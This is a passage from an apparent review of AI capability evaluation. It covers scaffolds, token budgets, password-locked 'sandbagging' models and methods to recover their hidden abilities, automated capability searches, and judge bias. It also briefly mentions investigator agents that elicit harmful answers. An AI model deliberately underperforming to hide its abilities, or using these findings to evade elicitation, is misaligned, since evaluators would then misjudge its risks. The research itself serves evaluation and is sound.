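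On the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 were 28 points apart when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and 14 points apart when those runs counted as failures. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder questions the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds.

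Some of the 28 points may come from differences in tools rather than planning. ReAct came with a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace also left the models' reasoning modes off, and a scaffold that forces a model to plan may help less when they are on.

The evaluation group METR found much smaller differences between scaffolds that were already good. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own general-purpose scaffolds with these two commercial coding products. METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data to check whether the differences could be due to chance. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, and with GPT-5,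 Codex did so in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The products may have done no better because their makers designed them for use with a person present. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help even though there was no user.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented at a 2026 conference, also found modest differences in success, of 0 to 8 points for the same model. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A wasteful scaffold can therefore lower a score by reaching the test's token limit sooner.

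### Repeated attempts and longer runs

An ability that works one time in twenty will usually look absent after a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. But a success is useful only if someone can recognize it. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that repeated attempts helped less than they could have, because the models often failed to pick out their own correct answers.

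McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested longer runs and repeated answers together in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from AISI. They gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per run, between ten and a thousand times the usual allowance. When the record of a run grew too long, the model replaced the older parts with its own summary. It could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other it was told only that its answer had been saved.

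Repeated submission helped on all five main benchmarks. Feedback mattered most for expert-knowledge questions and one set of software problems. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice items from the knowledge questions. Otherwise, a model told after each guess that it was wrong could have solved a four-option question by elimination in at most four tries. Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the use. Someone attacking a computer can see whether the attack worked, but a patient can't immediately tell whether medical advice was right.

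AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, reports how larger token budgets affected performance. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, no model improved when given more than the usual budget. In AISI's security tests, one recent model's time horizon, measured here at an 80% success rate, rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million. A tester who used only the smaller budget would have underestimated the model's time horizon by a factor of about six.

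An earlier study with the security firm Irregular found a simple pattern in these tests. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. If S₀ is the rate at budget T₀, then the rate at budget T is about

S = S₀ + b · log₂(T / T₀)

where b is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points for each. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger limit cost around $10 on average, so the expense comes mainly from the number of tasks and repeats.

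*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested whether agent systems keep improving with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, using chess-style Elo ratings to compare each system with itself at other budgets. Repeated sampling provides a standard for comparison. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, all equally likely to be the best, the side with ten has the best attempt 10 times out of 11. Those ten-to-one odds correspond to exactly 400 Elo points, so every tenfold increase in independent attempts adds 400 points, provided that someone can identify the best one. All four agent systems kept improving with larger budgets, but the gain from each further increase shrank after an early peak.

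The study of ten models reported a plateau instead. AISI used methods that compress the record of earlier work and the study did not, which may explain part of the disagreement. The type of task also matters. When METR quadrupled the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 32 million, the model's time horizon barely changed.

### Tuning on the test questions

Someone who tries many prompts and reports the best score is partly selecting for luck. Suppose that 20 prompts are equally good, and that with any of them a model answers half of all questions correctly. On a test of 100 questions, the scores will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of

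√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will score around 59%. On new questions it will fall back to 50%. Real inflation from 20 prompts is usually smaller, because some questions are hard whatever the prompt and the scores rise and fall together. It can also be much larger if the tester fine-tunes the model on the test questions, since the model can then memorize the answers.

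The remedy is to choose the method using one set of questions and report its score on another. AISI's checklist includes this kind of separation, along with a baseline and a pilot study.

Correcting faults can introduce a similar bias. METR looked for technical problems in tasks where Claude Code and Codex had done much worse than its own scaffolds, and it re-scored some correct answers that its software had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. Checking mainly the bad results favours Claude Code and Codex. They still did no better than METR's scaffolds, so the bias makes METR's conclusion more convincing.

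### Models with a planted ability

When researchers fail to elicit an ability from an ordinary model, either the model lacks it or their method is too weak. They can tell these apart using a planted-capability model, in which they have hidden an ability themselves and know how well the model can do. Such models also help them prepare for models that might deliberately score below their ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the best-known kind, the password-locked model, in 2024. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming version, for example, a model with seven billion weights imitated one with a single billion. They then tried to restore the ability without the password. Success in such experiments is often expressed as

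share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

Fine-tuning worked very well when the researchers had good demonstrations. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter contains less information than a full solution. Training on one group of problems also restored the ability to solve others, even when the researchers had locked the groups with different passwords.

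Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, often left the locked model far below its real ability, no matter how many the researchers used. The researchers point out that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A tester who can only demonstrate a task poorly may conclude that the model also does it poorly.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognize correct answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining errors in code. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at the problems, and so seldom produced a correct solution to reward. A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to get its first reward, so an ability that almost never appears by chance is hard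 to find this way.

### Activations and *The Elicitation Game*

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues used planted abilities to compare elicitation methods. They also used circuit-breaking to make some models harder to unlock. This training changes a locked model's internal activations as well as its answers when the password is missing. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King's *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), the study found that prompting and fine-tuning could restore hidden abilities, though only fine-tuning worked for writing programs, and that steering failed.

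Steering in that study meant adding a fixed amount to the activations. Le and colleagues instead set the activations to a particular value along one direction:

h_new = h − (h · v)v + t v

Here h is the list of activations and v is a direction, of length one, that separates the locked state from the unlocked one. The product h · v is the model's current position along that direction, and t is its position in the unlocked state. The formula replaces the current position with t.

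In one small model, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero, another common intervention, covered 29% of the distance and recovered about a third of the ability on average. An intervention that pushes in the right direction can therefore seem useless if it stops short of the threshold.

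Le and colleagues applied their method to a few layers in each of eleven locked models. On multiple-choice questions, it recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden ability, about as much as fine-tuning. It also recovered 99% and 94% in two of the locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, and 44% in a Gemma model. On programming tasks, it worked for three models specialized for code but recovered only 39% in a general one.

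This overturns the claim that intervening in activations can't restore a hidden ability, but it doesn't yet give an evaluator a practical tool. The researchers found v and t for the locked models by recording activations with the password present. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough, but a real evaluator, without the password, would have none. When Le and colleagues didn't use the password at all, they recovered only about 28% of the ability in a test of hazardous knowledge. A direction learned from school science questions also worked on hazardous biology, but a direction learned from one way of suppressing an ability mostly failed when the ability was suppressed another way.

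Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, worked under conditions closer to an evaluator's. They recorded which attention heads tend to vary together, compared an honest condition with a suppressed one, and looked for heads that had lost connections within their group. For locked models, they created the honest condition by prefilling instead of using the password. In prefilling, the tester writes the opening words of the model's answer, here a phrase that commits the model to answering correctly.

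They first switched off the selected heads in models whose instructions suppressed the ability. The accuracy of a Mistral model with 24 billion weights rose from about 24% to 53%, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 22%. This is persuasive evidence that the choice of heads matters. But instructions are an easy obstacle to overcome, because anything that makes the model ignore them will restore its normal behaviour. The gains from different methods also don't simply add up, since the same model reached only 36.75% when prefilling was used as well.

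### No method works best everywhere

Niyigaba and colleagues then tested two pairs of models from *The Elicitation Game*, tuning every method on separate questions. "Base" and "chat" are Mistral models before and after training for conversation. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small set of added weights. "Selected heads" means training small adjustments to the heads the researchers had identified. The figures are accuracies in percent, so they allow a comparison of the methods but don't show what share of the hidden ability each recovered.

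| Method | Locked base | Locked chat | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 57.84 | 51.35 | 26.76 | 28.11 |
| Prefilling | 57.03 | 50.27 | 60.81 | 25.41 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.24 | 21.46 | 55.19 | 33.95 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.16 | 17.78 | 58.43 | 29.41 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.62 | 15.51 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Selected heads | 52.27 | 51.62 | 57.08 | 39.19 |

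Five worked examples beat LoRA by almost 19 points on the locked base model, but LoRA beat them by more than 28 points on the circuit-broken version. Prefilling was the best method for the circuit-broken base model and among the worst for the chat version. An evaluator who tried only one method would have reached very different conclusions about models with the same kind of hidden ability.

Fine-tuning looks much weaker here than in the other studies, possibly because it used less training data. Niyigaba and colleagues' main comparison used only four demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. LoRA's results were also unstable, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points across five trials on the locked base model.

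Some of the high scores for circuit-broken models may also be misleading. When Le and colleagues applied their own method to a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, the method seemed to recover 89% of the ability if they scored only the model's choice of answer. But the model's text was often incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they required coherent answers. Testers who want to know whether a model could help someone with a real task should therefore read what it writes as well as check which answer it chooses.

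### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the training revealed an ability or taught it, and the score before training doesn't settle the matter either. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent ability and an absent one can start from exactly the same performance. They propose to measure how much information the model takes from its training examples:

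EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

ℓᵢ measures how unlikely the model rates the correct answer to example i just before training on that example. If the model gives the answer a probability of 1/8, ℓᵢ is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. L is the average of the same measure on new examples after training. The sum, called the excess description length, is the information from the training data that the model can use on new cases.

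Suppose two models both start at 3 bits of surprise per example and finish near zero. One needs a single example, so its total is about 3 bits. The other improves gradually over 1,000 examples, averaging 1.5 bits of surprise on each, so its total is about 1,500 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first model probably had most of the ability already.

*Bits That Count*, presented in 2026, applied the measure to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level. Controlled experiments linked the pattern to whether a model already had relevant knowledge.

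Restricting how much of a model can change gives similar evidence. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, describes training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters. This recovered up to half the performance gap between the pretrained model and one with full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If each parameter is 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of plain text. That is too little space for a course in mathematics, so most of what the model needed must have been in its other parameters.

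Showing that training added only a little information doesn't prove the model could already do the whole task, because that information may have been something the task required. Some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format, which Donoway and colleagues treat as separate from acquiring a capability. But a new skill can also take little information to describe. For example, a model might never have seen a code in which each letter stands for the one seven places later, but if it knows the alphabet, one sentence is enough to explain the code.

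Another sign that training drew out an ability instead of teaching it is that the model surpasses its teacher. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, the models became more accurate than Llama 7B itself. Copying the demonstrations can't explain the extra accuracy, so the models must have drawn on something they already had. A tester can also train a model on a few algebra examples and then test it on geometry, which those examples can't teach. Neither check sharply separates drawing out a skill from teaching it, and there may be no sharp boundary, because a model can have some parts of a skill and lack others.

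For judging risk, how much training a dangerous skill requires often matters more than whether the training drew out an existing skill or taught a new one. Almost anyone who can fine-tune the model can obtain a skill that requires training on only one example or adjusting a few hundred parameters, but far fewer people can obtain one that requires a large, specialized data set.

### Whether planted abilities resemble natural ones

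Greenblatt and colleagues give three reasons why planted abilities may be unusually easy to recover. First, a locked model may follow a simple rule about the password, while a natural ability may depend on context in much more complicated ways. Second, a locked model imitates a weaker model that attempts the task, so it sometimes succeeds, and reinforcement learning can reward those successes. Third, the researchers had trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to draw out than a natural one.

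An experiment tested part of this worry with small networks that learned simple chains of functions. Networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as networks locked afterwards by fine-tuning, but the amount was still small. This is reassuring about one difference between planted and natural abilities, though the result may not hold for language models, which are far larger.

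Le and colleagues varied how the suppression arose. They used reinforcement learning to produce models that performed worse on one kind of prompt, without a password. When the answer was a single choice, their recovery method restored 95 to 101% of the ability in three families of models. When the suppression covered a longer written answer, the method failed in three of four usable runs. How easily an ability can be recovered evidently depends on how it was hidden, and nobody chooses how a natural ability is hidden.

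The known cases of hidden abilities in ordinary models also seem different from password locks. Rewording the prompt was enough to help PaLM write in the right language, and worked examples largely made up for Qwen3-0.6B's misplaced cut-off. Other abilities need more computation or a tool. Tests on password-locked models can't measure how well a method removes obstacles like these, so a method that does poorly on locked models may still be the right one for an ordinary model.

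Researchers could test elicitation methods on older models, because many of these models are now known to have abilities that the first tests missed. A tester could take models with public weights that predate those discoveries, develop each method on one set of abilities, and count how many of the others it finds. The test would also have to include abilities that the models lacked, to show how often a method teaches a skill instead of revealing one.

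## Automated searches for unknown capabilities

Controlled tests, measurements inside models and elicitation experiments all begin when someone suspects that a model has an ability. The work on page layout, for example, began after researchers happened to notice the skill in GPT-3.5-Turbo. Automated searches try to identify many possible abilities, usually by having one model invent tasks for another. Searches over a model's internal features have a similar aim.

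### How Automated Capability Discovery works

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a search method called ACD. One language model, the "scientist", generates tasks, and another, the "subject", attempts them. The same model can play both roles. The tasks are grouped into families, each of which is a short Python program containing two tasks that measure one ability, the instructions for each task, and a function that scores an answer as 1 or 0.

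The search starts from an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating "Hello, world!", and repeats these steps:

1. The scientist receives the code of an earlier family at which the subject succeeded, along with summaries of other families.
2. It writes a new family. If code can check the answer, the scoring function does so. Otherwise the function asks a judge, which is another copy of GPT-4o.
3. The subject attempts the tasks, writing out its reasoning first. The scientist sees the result and can revise the family up to five times to fix mistakes or change the difficulty.
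4. The software turns the family's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the five most similar families in the archive. GPT-4o compares them and decides whether the new family is "interestingly new". If not, the search discards it.
5. The archive records the new family as a success or a failure, based on five attempts and a threshold of 60%.

After 5,000 rounds, a clustering algorithm groups families with similar descriptions. GPT-4o names each group and writes a report on the subject's strengths and weaknesses.

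A full run with GPT-4o in both roles cost $450, or 9 cents a round. It kept 1,330 families, at about 34 cents each.

### One task from start to finish

One task family that GPT-4o generated for itself tests whether a model can carry out several instructions in order. The model must reverse a sentence's word order, capitalize the first letter of each word, and replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o answered "Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The". ACD recorded a failure because "dog" had not been replaced, and Lu and colleagues present the case as a surprising inability to follow simple instructions.

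Working through the steps literally gives a different verdict:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. |
| Reverse the words | dog. lazy the over jumps fox brown quick The |
| Capitalize each word | Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The |
| Replace "dog" with "cat" | Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The |

By the last step, the text no longer contains "dog" in lower case. Python's standard replace function is case-sensitive, so it would return exactly what GPT-4o wrote. Many people would still expect "Cat." as the first word, but the instruction is ambiguous, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-4o can't do the task. Doing the replacement first would remove the ambiguity.

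### What three searches found

Lu and colleagues ran ACD with three pairs of models. The last column is the average of the success rates they report for each group of tasks, weighted by group size.

| Scientist | Subject | Families kept | Groups | Scored as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 | 90% |

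The groups include legal drafting, recipes, debugging and musical notation. GPT-4o did worst in advanced mathematics, at 55%, and Llama did worst in puzzles, at 28%. Some failures are clear. When told to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. Llama could not rotate a three-by-three grid, and on one logic puzzle it repeated the same deduction until it ran out of tokens.

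To check the automated scoring, Lu and colleagues paid people who had used language models to review the tasks GPT-4o had set itself. The reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated verdicts on the answers matched the reviewers' with an F-score of 0.86, but were slightly too generous.

An F-score of 0.86 can be less impressive than it looks when most answers are right. If people accept 75% of the answers, a judge that accepts every answer has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, so

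F = 2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1) ≈ 0.86

Lu and colleagues call their scores by difficulty "class-balanced", which may mean that they corrected for this. But those scores fell for the tasks that reviewers rated very difficult. Reviewers accepted far fewer answers on harder tasks, while the automated scoring accepted about as many as on easier ones. Unexpected abilities are most likely to turn up among hard tasks, where the scoring is least reliable. The reviewers probably made mistakes there too, because they had at most two minutes per task.

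Choosing which results deserve attention was also difficult. Reviewers called about 37% of the results surprising, which was too many to be useful, and GPT-4o's choices often didn't match the researchers' opinions. So Lu and colleagues picked the highlights by hand.

Several of these highlights do not hold up. Lu and colleagues describe one, a logic puzzle about five houses, as a new 17-clue variant of "Einstein's riddle" that they could not find online. The version they print in full has 15 clues, which match, in the same order, those in a puzzle that *Life International* magazine published in 1962, so GPT-4o could have remembered the answer. In another supposed success, GPT-4o described a solid from three flat views as a pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5, which is contradictory.

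Some answers from the search led by Claude don't match their questions. When asked to write a sentence in the invented language Lojban, GPT-4o apparently discussed another language, Ithkuil, and ACD counted this as a success. When asked for a cipher that replaces letters with colours, GPT-4o used animals, and ACD counted this as a failure. But GPT-4o encoded all 16 letters of the message correctly under the animal key. Every task family contains two tasks, so the printed examples most likely pair the question from one task with the answer to the other. If so, ACD may have failed a correct answer to the cipher task.

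These are only a few examples out of thousands, so they don't give an error rate for the whole archive. They do show that someone needs to check ACD's results by working through the tasks. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method to supplement existing tests, not replace them.

### Other ways to automate the search

Models were writing tests for other models before ACD. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write questions that provoked harmful answers from another, and later had models write large sets of questions about behaviours such as agreeing too readily with the user. The models wrote the questions, but the researchers still had to decide in advance which behaviours to look for.

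Investigator agents also search for behaviours specified in advance. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to take a description of a behaviour and write prompts that produce it. The prompts worked for every item in a subset of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and caused the target model to make things up 85% of the time. Petri, an auditing tool, uses longer conversations in which an auditor model simulates a situation, including users and tools, and a judge model grades the target's behaviour. According to *Audit tools of the trade*, a 2026 study of Petri, the results can depend on what background material the auditor receives.

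These agents are useful when a tester already suspects that a model can do something under the right prompt, because they can try far more prompts than a person could. But they can't identify which abilities to suspect.

A third approach chooses each test by how much it would reduce uncertainty. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, then write 8,529 problems. Their method, ACE, places each capability on a two-dimensional map where similar descriptions are close together. It then uses a model's scores on tested capabilities to predict its scores on nearby untested ones, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

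ACE assumes that scores vary smoothly across the map. In the simplest case, with one tested capability and no noise, the remaining uncertainty about another capability is

V = 1 − k²

where k is the assumed correlation between the two scores and V is measured relative to the uncertainty before any test. If k is 0.9, V is 0.19, so a test there would add little. If k is 0.3, V is 0.91. One version of ACE tests the capability with the highest V next, and another chooses the test that would most reduce V across the whole map. The second version reduced uncertainty faster in the researchers' trial with o3-mini, although the two were about equally good at reducing prediction error.

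In a manual check of 180 problems, the automated verification accepted 159 solutions, one of them wrong, and rejected 14 correct ones. This is a better record than ACD's, which is unsurprising because most mathematical problems have a single answer.

But the smoothness assumption makes latent capabilities harder to find. An unexpected ability is often one that a model has despite doing poorly on similar tasks. ACE would confidently predict a low score there and might never run the test. The formula for V also uses only distances on the map, not test results, so with a fixed correlation rule, a surprisingly good score wouldn't lead the search to explore that area further. To find a model's strengths, Afkanpour and colleagues suggest a different selection rule that favours high predicted scores as well as high uncertainty.

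### Searches published in 2026

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues at Sakana AI, 2026) presents AC/DC, ACD's most direct successor. AC/DC creates new models by mixing the weights of existing ones while a scientist model invents tasks to test them. The scientist model must attempt each task itself, which exposes faulty scoring code. If none of the models can solve a task, the search restores the earlier task it was derived from.

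Dai and colleagues measured coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Groups of eight small models covered on average 3.0% more than GPT-4o did, but GPT-4o had only one attempt per question. Compared with a single small model that made eight attempts, the gain was 2.0%. The result suggests that using invented tasks to guide model development can improve coverage on ordinary benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the search discovered a previously unknown kind of ability.

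Dropping unsolved tasks makes sense for breeding models, but it could hide latent capabilities, because a task that needs a better prompt or a longer run looks at first like one that no model can do.

Other recent searches look for weaknesses. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) uses one model to identify mathematical skills that another model may lack, based on problems it keeps getting wrong, and to write new problems that require those skills. The tested model scored as low as 45% on the new problems, compared with 77% on the standard MATH benchmark. *AutoSciBench* (2026) generates scientific tasks and revises them based on agents' attempts, partly to block shortcuts. This automates some of the work that Brannon and Terrace did when they kept changing the pictures for their macaques. Both methods produce harder tests, which help prevent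 false positives but are not designed to find abilities that existing tests have missed.

### Judges with the same blind spots as the subject

In ACD's first run, GPT-4o invented the tasks, answered them, decided which were new and judged the answers that code couldn't check. A mistake that GPT-4o tends to make could pass through every stage, and the pyramid with two heights may be an example.

Studies of automated judges support this worry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) asked a model to choose between an answer improved with a user's feedback and one improved without it. The model preferred the right one 87.7% of the time when it could fix the problem without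 feedback, and 72.2% when it couldn't. Judges thus tend to be less reliable on tasks they can't do themselves.

Having a model write the test also introduces bias. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that models did better on translation tests they had written themselves. The effect grew when the same model also judged the answers, and each model then ranked itself first.

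Afkanpour and colleagues propose a panel of different models, combined with statistical methods that estimate how reliable each member is. Lu and colleagues propose using several scientists and a better judge. Suppose that three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is then right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If all three judges make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and their unanimous agreement makes the errors harder to notice. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a bias that judges share, so adding more judges doesn't remove it. Their ratings of how wordy a text was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

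Checking answers without a judge is safer where the task allows it. *Fig* (2026) tests how models behave in multiplayer games and changes the rules to create opportunities for a particular behaviour, so researchers can answer some questions from the game record. The "dog" and "cat" task shows that automatic checks can also be wrong, but anyone can read the code and find the mistake.

### New wording and new skills

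About 20% of proposed tasks still passed ACD's novelty check after 5,000 rounds. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o has more abilities to discover. The result could also mean that GPT-4o can keep rephrasing tasks that need the same skill, since the check is based mainly on task descriptions.

Nine of the 46 groups from Claude's search, with 633 tasks between them, have "quantum" in their names. They include quantum-inspired music, storytelling and linguistics. The subjects differ, but a model may be able to do well on many of them just by writing plausible proposals in technical language.

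*QD-Rec* (2026), a search for better recommendations that also uses a language model to check novelty, measured this effect. Its archive kept growing, but the average difference between entries changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. This is probably because each new entry differed from its nearest neighbours but stayed within the range already covered. ACD also compares each new task with its neighbours, so it may have the same problem.

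The results also depend heavily on which model is the scientist. Three shorter runs with GPT-4o in both roles produced similar collections of tasks, which Lu and colleagues call a stable "capability signature" of the subject. But when Claude replaced GPT-4o as scientist, the tasks changed considerably even though the subject was the same. The signature therefore partly reflects the tasks the scientist tends to propose.

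A better test of novelty would look at which models succeed. Give two tasks, a and b, to M different models, and let x be 1 if a model solves a task and 0 if it doesn't. The share of models for which the two results differ is

d(a, b) = (1/M) Σ |xₐₘ − x_bₘ|

If d is close to zero across many varied models, there is no evidence that the two tasks require different skills, however different they sound. If many models solve one task but not the other, the tasks probably differ in more than wording, though they may differ only in difficulty or answer format. AC/DC already records which models solve which tasks, so this comparison would take little extra work.

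### Tasks beyond the scientist's own abilities

*Ask-E* (2026) argues that automated benchmarks can test only models weaker than the one that wrote them, because a model can't supply a reliable answer to a question it can't solve. *AutoCode* (2025) provides a counterexample, in which language models wrote valid programming problems that they could not solve themselves, though people and other models could. A model can therefore write questions beyond its ability if the answers come from another source, such as a program, an experiment or a human expert.

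Inventing a new kind of task is harder. AutoCode's problems mostly recombined existing ideas. Lu and colleagues argue that Llama 3's failures were real discoveries for GPT-4o, whose training data ended before Llama 3 came out. But they also say such failures were already known in small models, so GPT-4o could have guessed where to look.

ACD also can't reveal abilities that depend on images, tools or long tasks, because it uses single text questions and caps each response at 1,000 tokens. It can find abilities that nobody has tested, but it will often miss those that appear only after careful elicitation, because the subject model attempts each task with a standard prompt.

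An automated search also has to recognize unexpected results. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In over 90% of attempts at one benchmark, the agents saw a description of a command that returned the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have treated using it as cheating, and an agent told to look for surprises might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent will follow up on an odd finding.

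Researchers could test how well these searches work by planting an unusual skill in a model, such as reading an invented notation, and giving the scientist no hint about it. They could count how often the search proposes a task that reveals the skill. Running the same search on models without the skill would show how often it reports an ability that isn't there. *AuditBench* (2026) does something similar for behaviours. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 tries to identify it, with 16 attempts for each model and set of tools.

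## Capabilities discovered by developers, users and outside testers

People have discovered many unexpected abilities without a systematic search, by giving a model an unusual task and seeing it succeed. Like a case report in medicine, a good account of such a discovery proves that something can happen, but not how often. Its value depends on who found the ability, how they found it, how soon after training they found it, and how strong the evidence is that the developer hadn't trained for it.

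### GPT-3 and computer code

OpenAI built GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, to predict the next word in a text. The model's ability to write computer code surprised even its designers, according to The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020).

Users found part of this ability within weeks of the release. According to the essayist Gwern, Sharif Shameem discovered that GPT-3 could write code for web pages from descriptions such as "5 buttons, each with a random color and number between 1–10". The code often worked or needed only small repairs. *Fun with GPT-3*, a blog post from 18 July 2020, already mentions Shameem's code generator. Jordan Singer, a designer at the payments company Square, gave the model several descriptions of phone apps with matching code for the design program Figma. GPT-3 then wrote code for new descriptions, usually with a mistake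 or two that he had to fix.

OpenAI's staff had also noticed that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested this skill on 164 programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because the code-sharing site GitHub, a large source of training data, already contained solutions to many existing ones. A program counted as correct only if it passed every automatic check.

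Their summary gives GPT-3 a score of 0%, but the model in that experiment had 12 billion weights, while the full GPT-3 had about 175 billion. The score is therefore weak evidence of what the full model could do, even though it seems to contradict the users' demonstrations. Those demonstrations also involved easier tasks, and people tend to publish the attempts that work.

Results on the same test suggest that the amount of code in the training text contributed to this skill. GPT-Neo, a public model whose training data was 8% GitHub code, solved 6.4% of the problems in one attempt and 21.3% in 100 attempts. OpenAI's general models of similar size solved almost none in either case, though the models also differed in other respects, so this is not a controlled comparison. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) likewise attributes the coding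 ability of the largest GPT-3 models to code with written specifications in their training data. Chen and colleagues' statement that GPT-3 was "not explicitly trained for code generation" therefore describes OpenAI's aim, since the training data still contained examples of code.

OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python code. The largest resulting model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt. Most of this ability probably came from the fine-tuning rather than from the original GPT model. Starting from a GPT model made training faster, but the final result was no better than when the researchers started from scratch.

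### Why a million users might find more than a thousand testers

*Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a press report of conference remarks by Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI found during training that GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python, but learned from a user's tweet that it could make websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. He also worried that he could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

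The arithmetic supports him, at least for rare discoveries, because the chance of finding an ability grows with the number of independent users, as it does with a model's repeated attempts. If each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying the right task and noticing the result, a thousand testers have about a 1% chance of finding the ability, while a million users are almost certain to find it.

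The website example needed far fewer people, however. In 2020 OpenAI had given only a limited number of testers access to GPT-3. These testers probably discovered the capability because they wanted different things from the model than its developers did. If everyone on a testing team has a similar background, each person may have almost no chance of trying the right task, and hiring more people like them will barely help.

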